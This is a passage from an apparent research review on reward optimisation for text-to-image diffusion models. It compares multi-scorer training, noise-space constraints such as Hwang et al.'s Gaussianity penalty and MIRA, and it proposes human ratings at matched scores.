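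Training on several scorers at once also holds back progress on each one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on GenEval alone, but 0.924 when trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. Its HPS score was 0.313 with the three scorers and 0.364 with HPS alone. Some of the benefit of several scorers could therefore come from optimising each of them less. He and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on a mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than it did with GARDO, which uses the extra scorers only to decide where the penalty applies.

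Using several scorers helps only if they have different weaknesses. In the 2014 fooling-image experiments, averaging three networks made fooling images harder to find but did not prevent them. HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score all build on CLIP, so they may well share some of its errors. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier improvement but left both the saturated colours and the structural faults. Neither scorer detected those faults well, so adding their scores together could not supply the missing information. ArtifactReward probably helped because it measured something the others did not.

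### Constraining the starting noise

A search can also raise the score with the generator's weights fixed, by changing the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. This is closer to the 2016 searches over a generator's code, which gave better images when the code stayed within its usual range. The noise needs a similar restriction because the generator learned to start from independent random numbers, and the search can turn them into something quite different.

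*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) examines what such a restriction has to check. The generator it uses, FLUX, starts from a vector of 65,536 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ReNO, an earlier method, constrains only the vector's length (its Euclidean norm). But a checkerboard of +1s and −1s, which is nothing like random noise, has the right mean and variance and almost exactly the right length.

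Their penalty therefore has two parts. One compares the mean and the average square of the numbers with the values for a normal distribution. The other uses the Fourier transform, because random noise has about the same strength at every frequency, while a regular pattern concentrates its strength at a few. If x̂_k is the Fourier coefficient at frequency k and D the length of the list, the second part is

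average over groups B of | average over k in B of |x̂_k|/√D − 0.875 |

Each group contains 16 frequencies chosen at random, and 0.875 is roughly the average for true noise. Grouping lets individual frequencies vary, as they do in true noise.

When optimisation started from a checkerboard, the ReNO constraint left the pattern visible after 10,000 steps, whereas the new penalty produced noise-like numbers and a clean picture of a guitar. Hwang and colleagues then searched for noise that would raise the Aesthetic Score of animal pictures. Without a constraint, the Aesthetic Score rose over 500 steps while two other scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward, fell steadily. With their penalty, all three scores ended higher than with any rival constraint. They conclude that the penalty effectively prevents reward hacking.

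They also warn that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is random. One reason may be that the method shuffles the numbers before each calculation, and a shuffled checkerboard has much the same spectrum as random noise. More generally, a list of 65,536 numbers can vary enormously while still matching a handful of statistics.

### Whether close noise gives close images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that constraining the noise is the wrong approach. A tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture, and they prove that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. Their method, MIRA, penalises an estimate of the change in the images instead:

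β Σ_t σ_t² ( ‖s(x_t|z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t|z)‖² )

Here z₀ is the original noise, z the optimised noise, s the diffusion model's estimate of the score ∇log p_t, and σ_t² the noise variance at step t. Zhai and colleagues derive this as a practical substitute for the KL divergence between images generated from z and those generated from z₀.

Their proof counts against methods that rely on small changes to the noise, but not really against Hwang and colleagues, whose penalty does not require z to stay close to z₀. Two independent noise samples for FLUX are typically about 362 apart, further than the length of either (about 256), and both normally lead to ordinary pictures. Naturalness depends on whether the noise is typical, not on whether it has moved, so a large change in the picture may simply mean a different natural picture.

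The two papers also tested different things.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty measures | Statistics of the noise | Estimated change in the images |
| Generators | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SDXL-Turbo |
| Search steps | 500 | 50 |
| Main scores maximised | Aesthetic Score, PickScore | Aesthetic Score, HPSv2, PickScore, brightness, darkness |
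| Judges | Learned scorers left out of the search | GPT-4o and people |

Both papers report better results than ReNO and DNO, another earlier method that penalises improbable noise, but those comparisons do not show which of the two new penalties is better. Hwang and colleagues ran the longer search, so theirs is the stronger test of whether a constraint holds. Zhai and colleagues judged the results more reliably, by asking people to compare the pictures. When the search maximised the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. With HPSv2 as the score, people preferred MIRA to DNO in 55.8% of comparisons on SDXL, and to ReNO in 63.4% on SDXL-Turbo.

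The difference is clearest in the search for dark pictures, where DNO produced almost black images that left out the white cat in the caption, while MIRA darkened the scene and kept the cat. On a measure that MIRA does not optimise, its pictures were also closer to a set of 900 from the unmodified generator, with a distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO.

However, MIRA also reached lower Aesthetic Scores than DNO. People may have preferred MIRA's pictures partly because its search raised the score less, in which case stopping DNO earlier might have worked nearly as well. The dispute about the KL penalty involves the same uncertainty.

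### Comparing pictures at equal scores

Human ratings at matched scores would settle much of this. Researchers could tune one generator several times with the same scorer, first with no penalty and then with several values of β, and save a copy whenever the score passes a fixed level, such as 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 on GenEval. Raters who don't know which run produced each picture would then compare pictures with the same caption and score level, choose the more natural one, and mark any faults.

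If Liang and colleagues are right, the ratings at each level will be about the same for every β, and the runs will differ only in how long they took to reach it. If the penalty does more than delay the flaws, pictures from the penalised runs will look better at the same score, and the difference should grow at higher levels. Some runs with a large β will never reach those levels, and researchers should report that instead of comparing those runs at the highest score they reached.

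The experiment would need at least one scorer that checks objects and one that predicts preference, since the penalty may help only with the first. The same comparison, matched on the main score, could include GARDO and a run with several scorers. It could also include the two noise penalties, run on the same generator for at least 500 steps.
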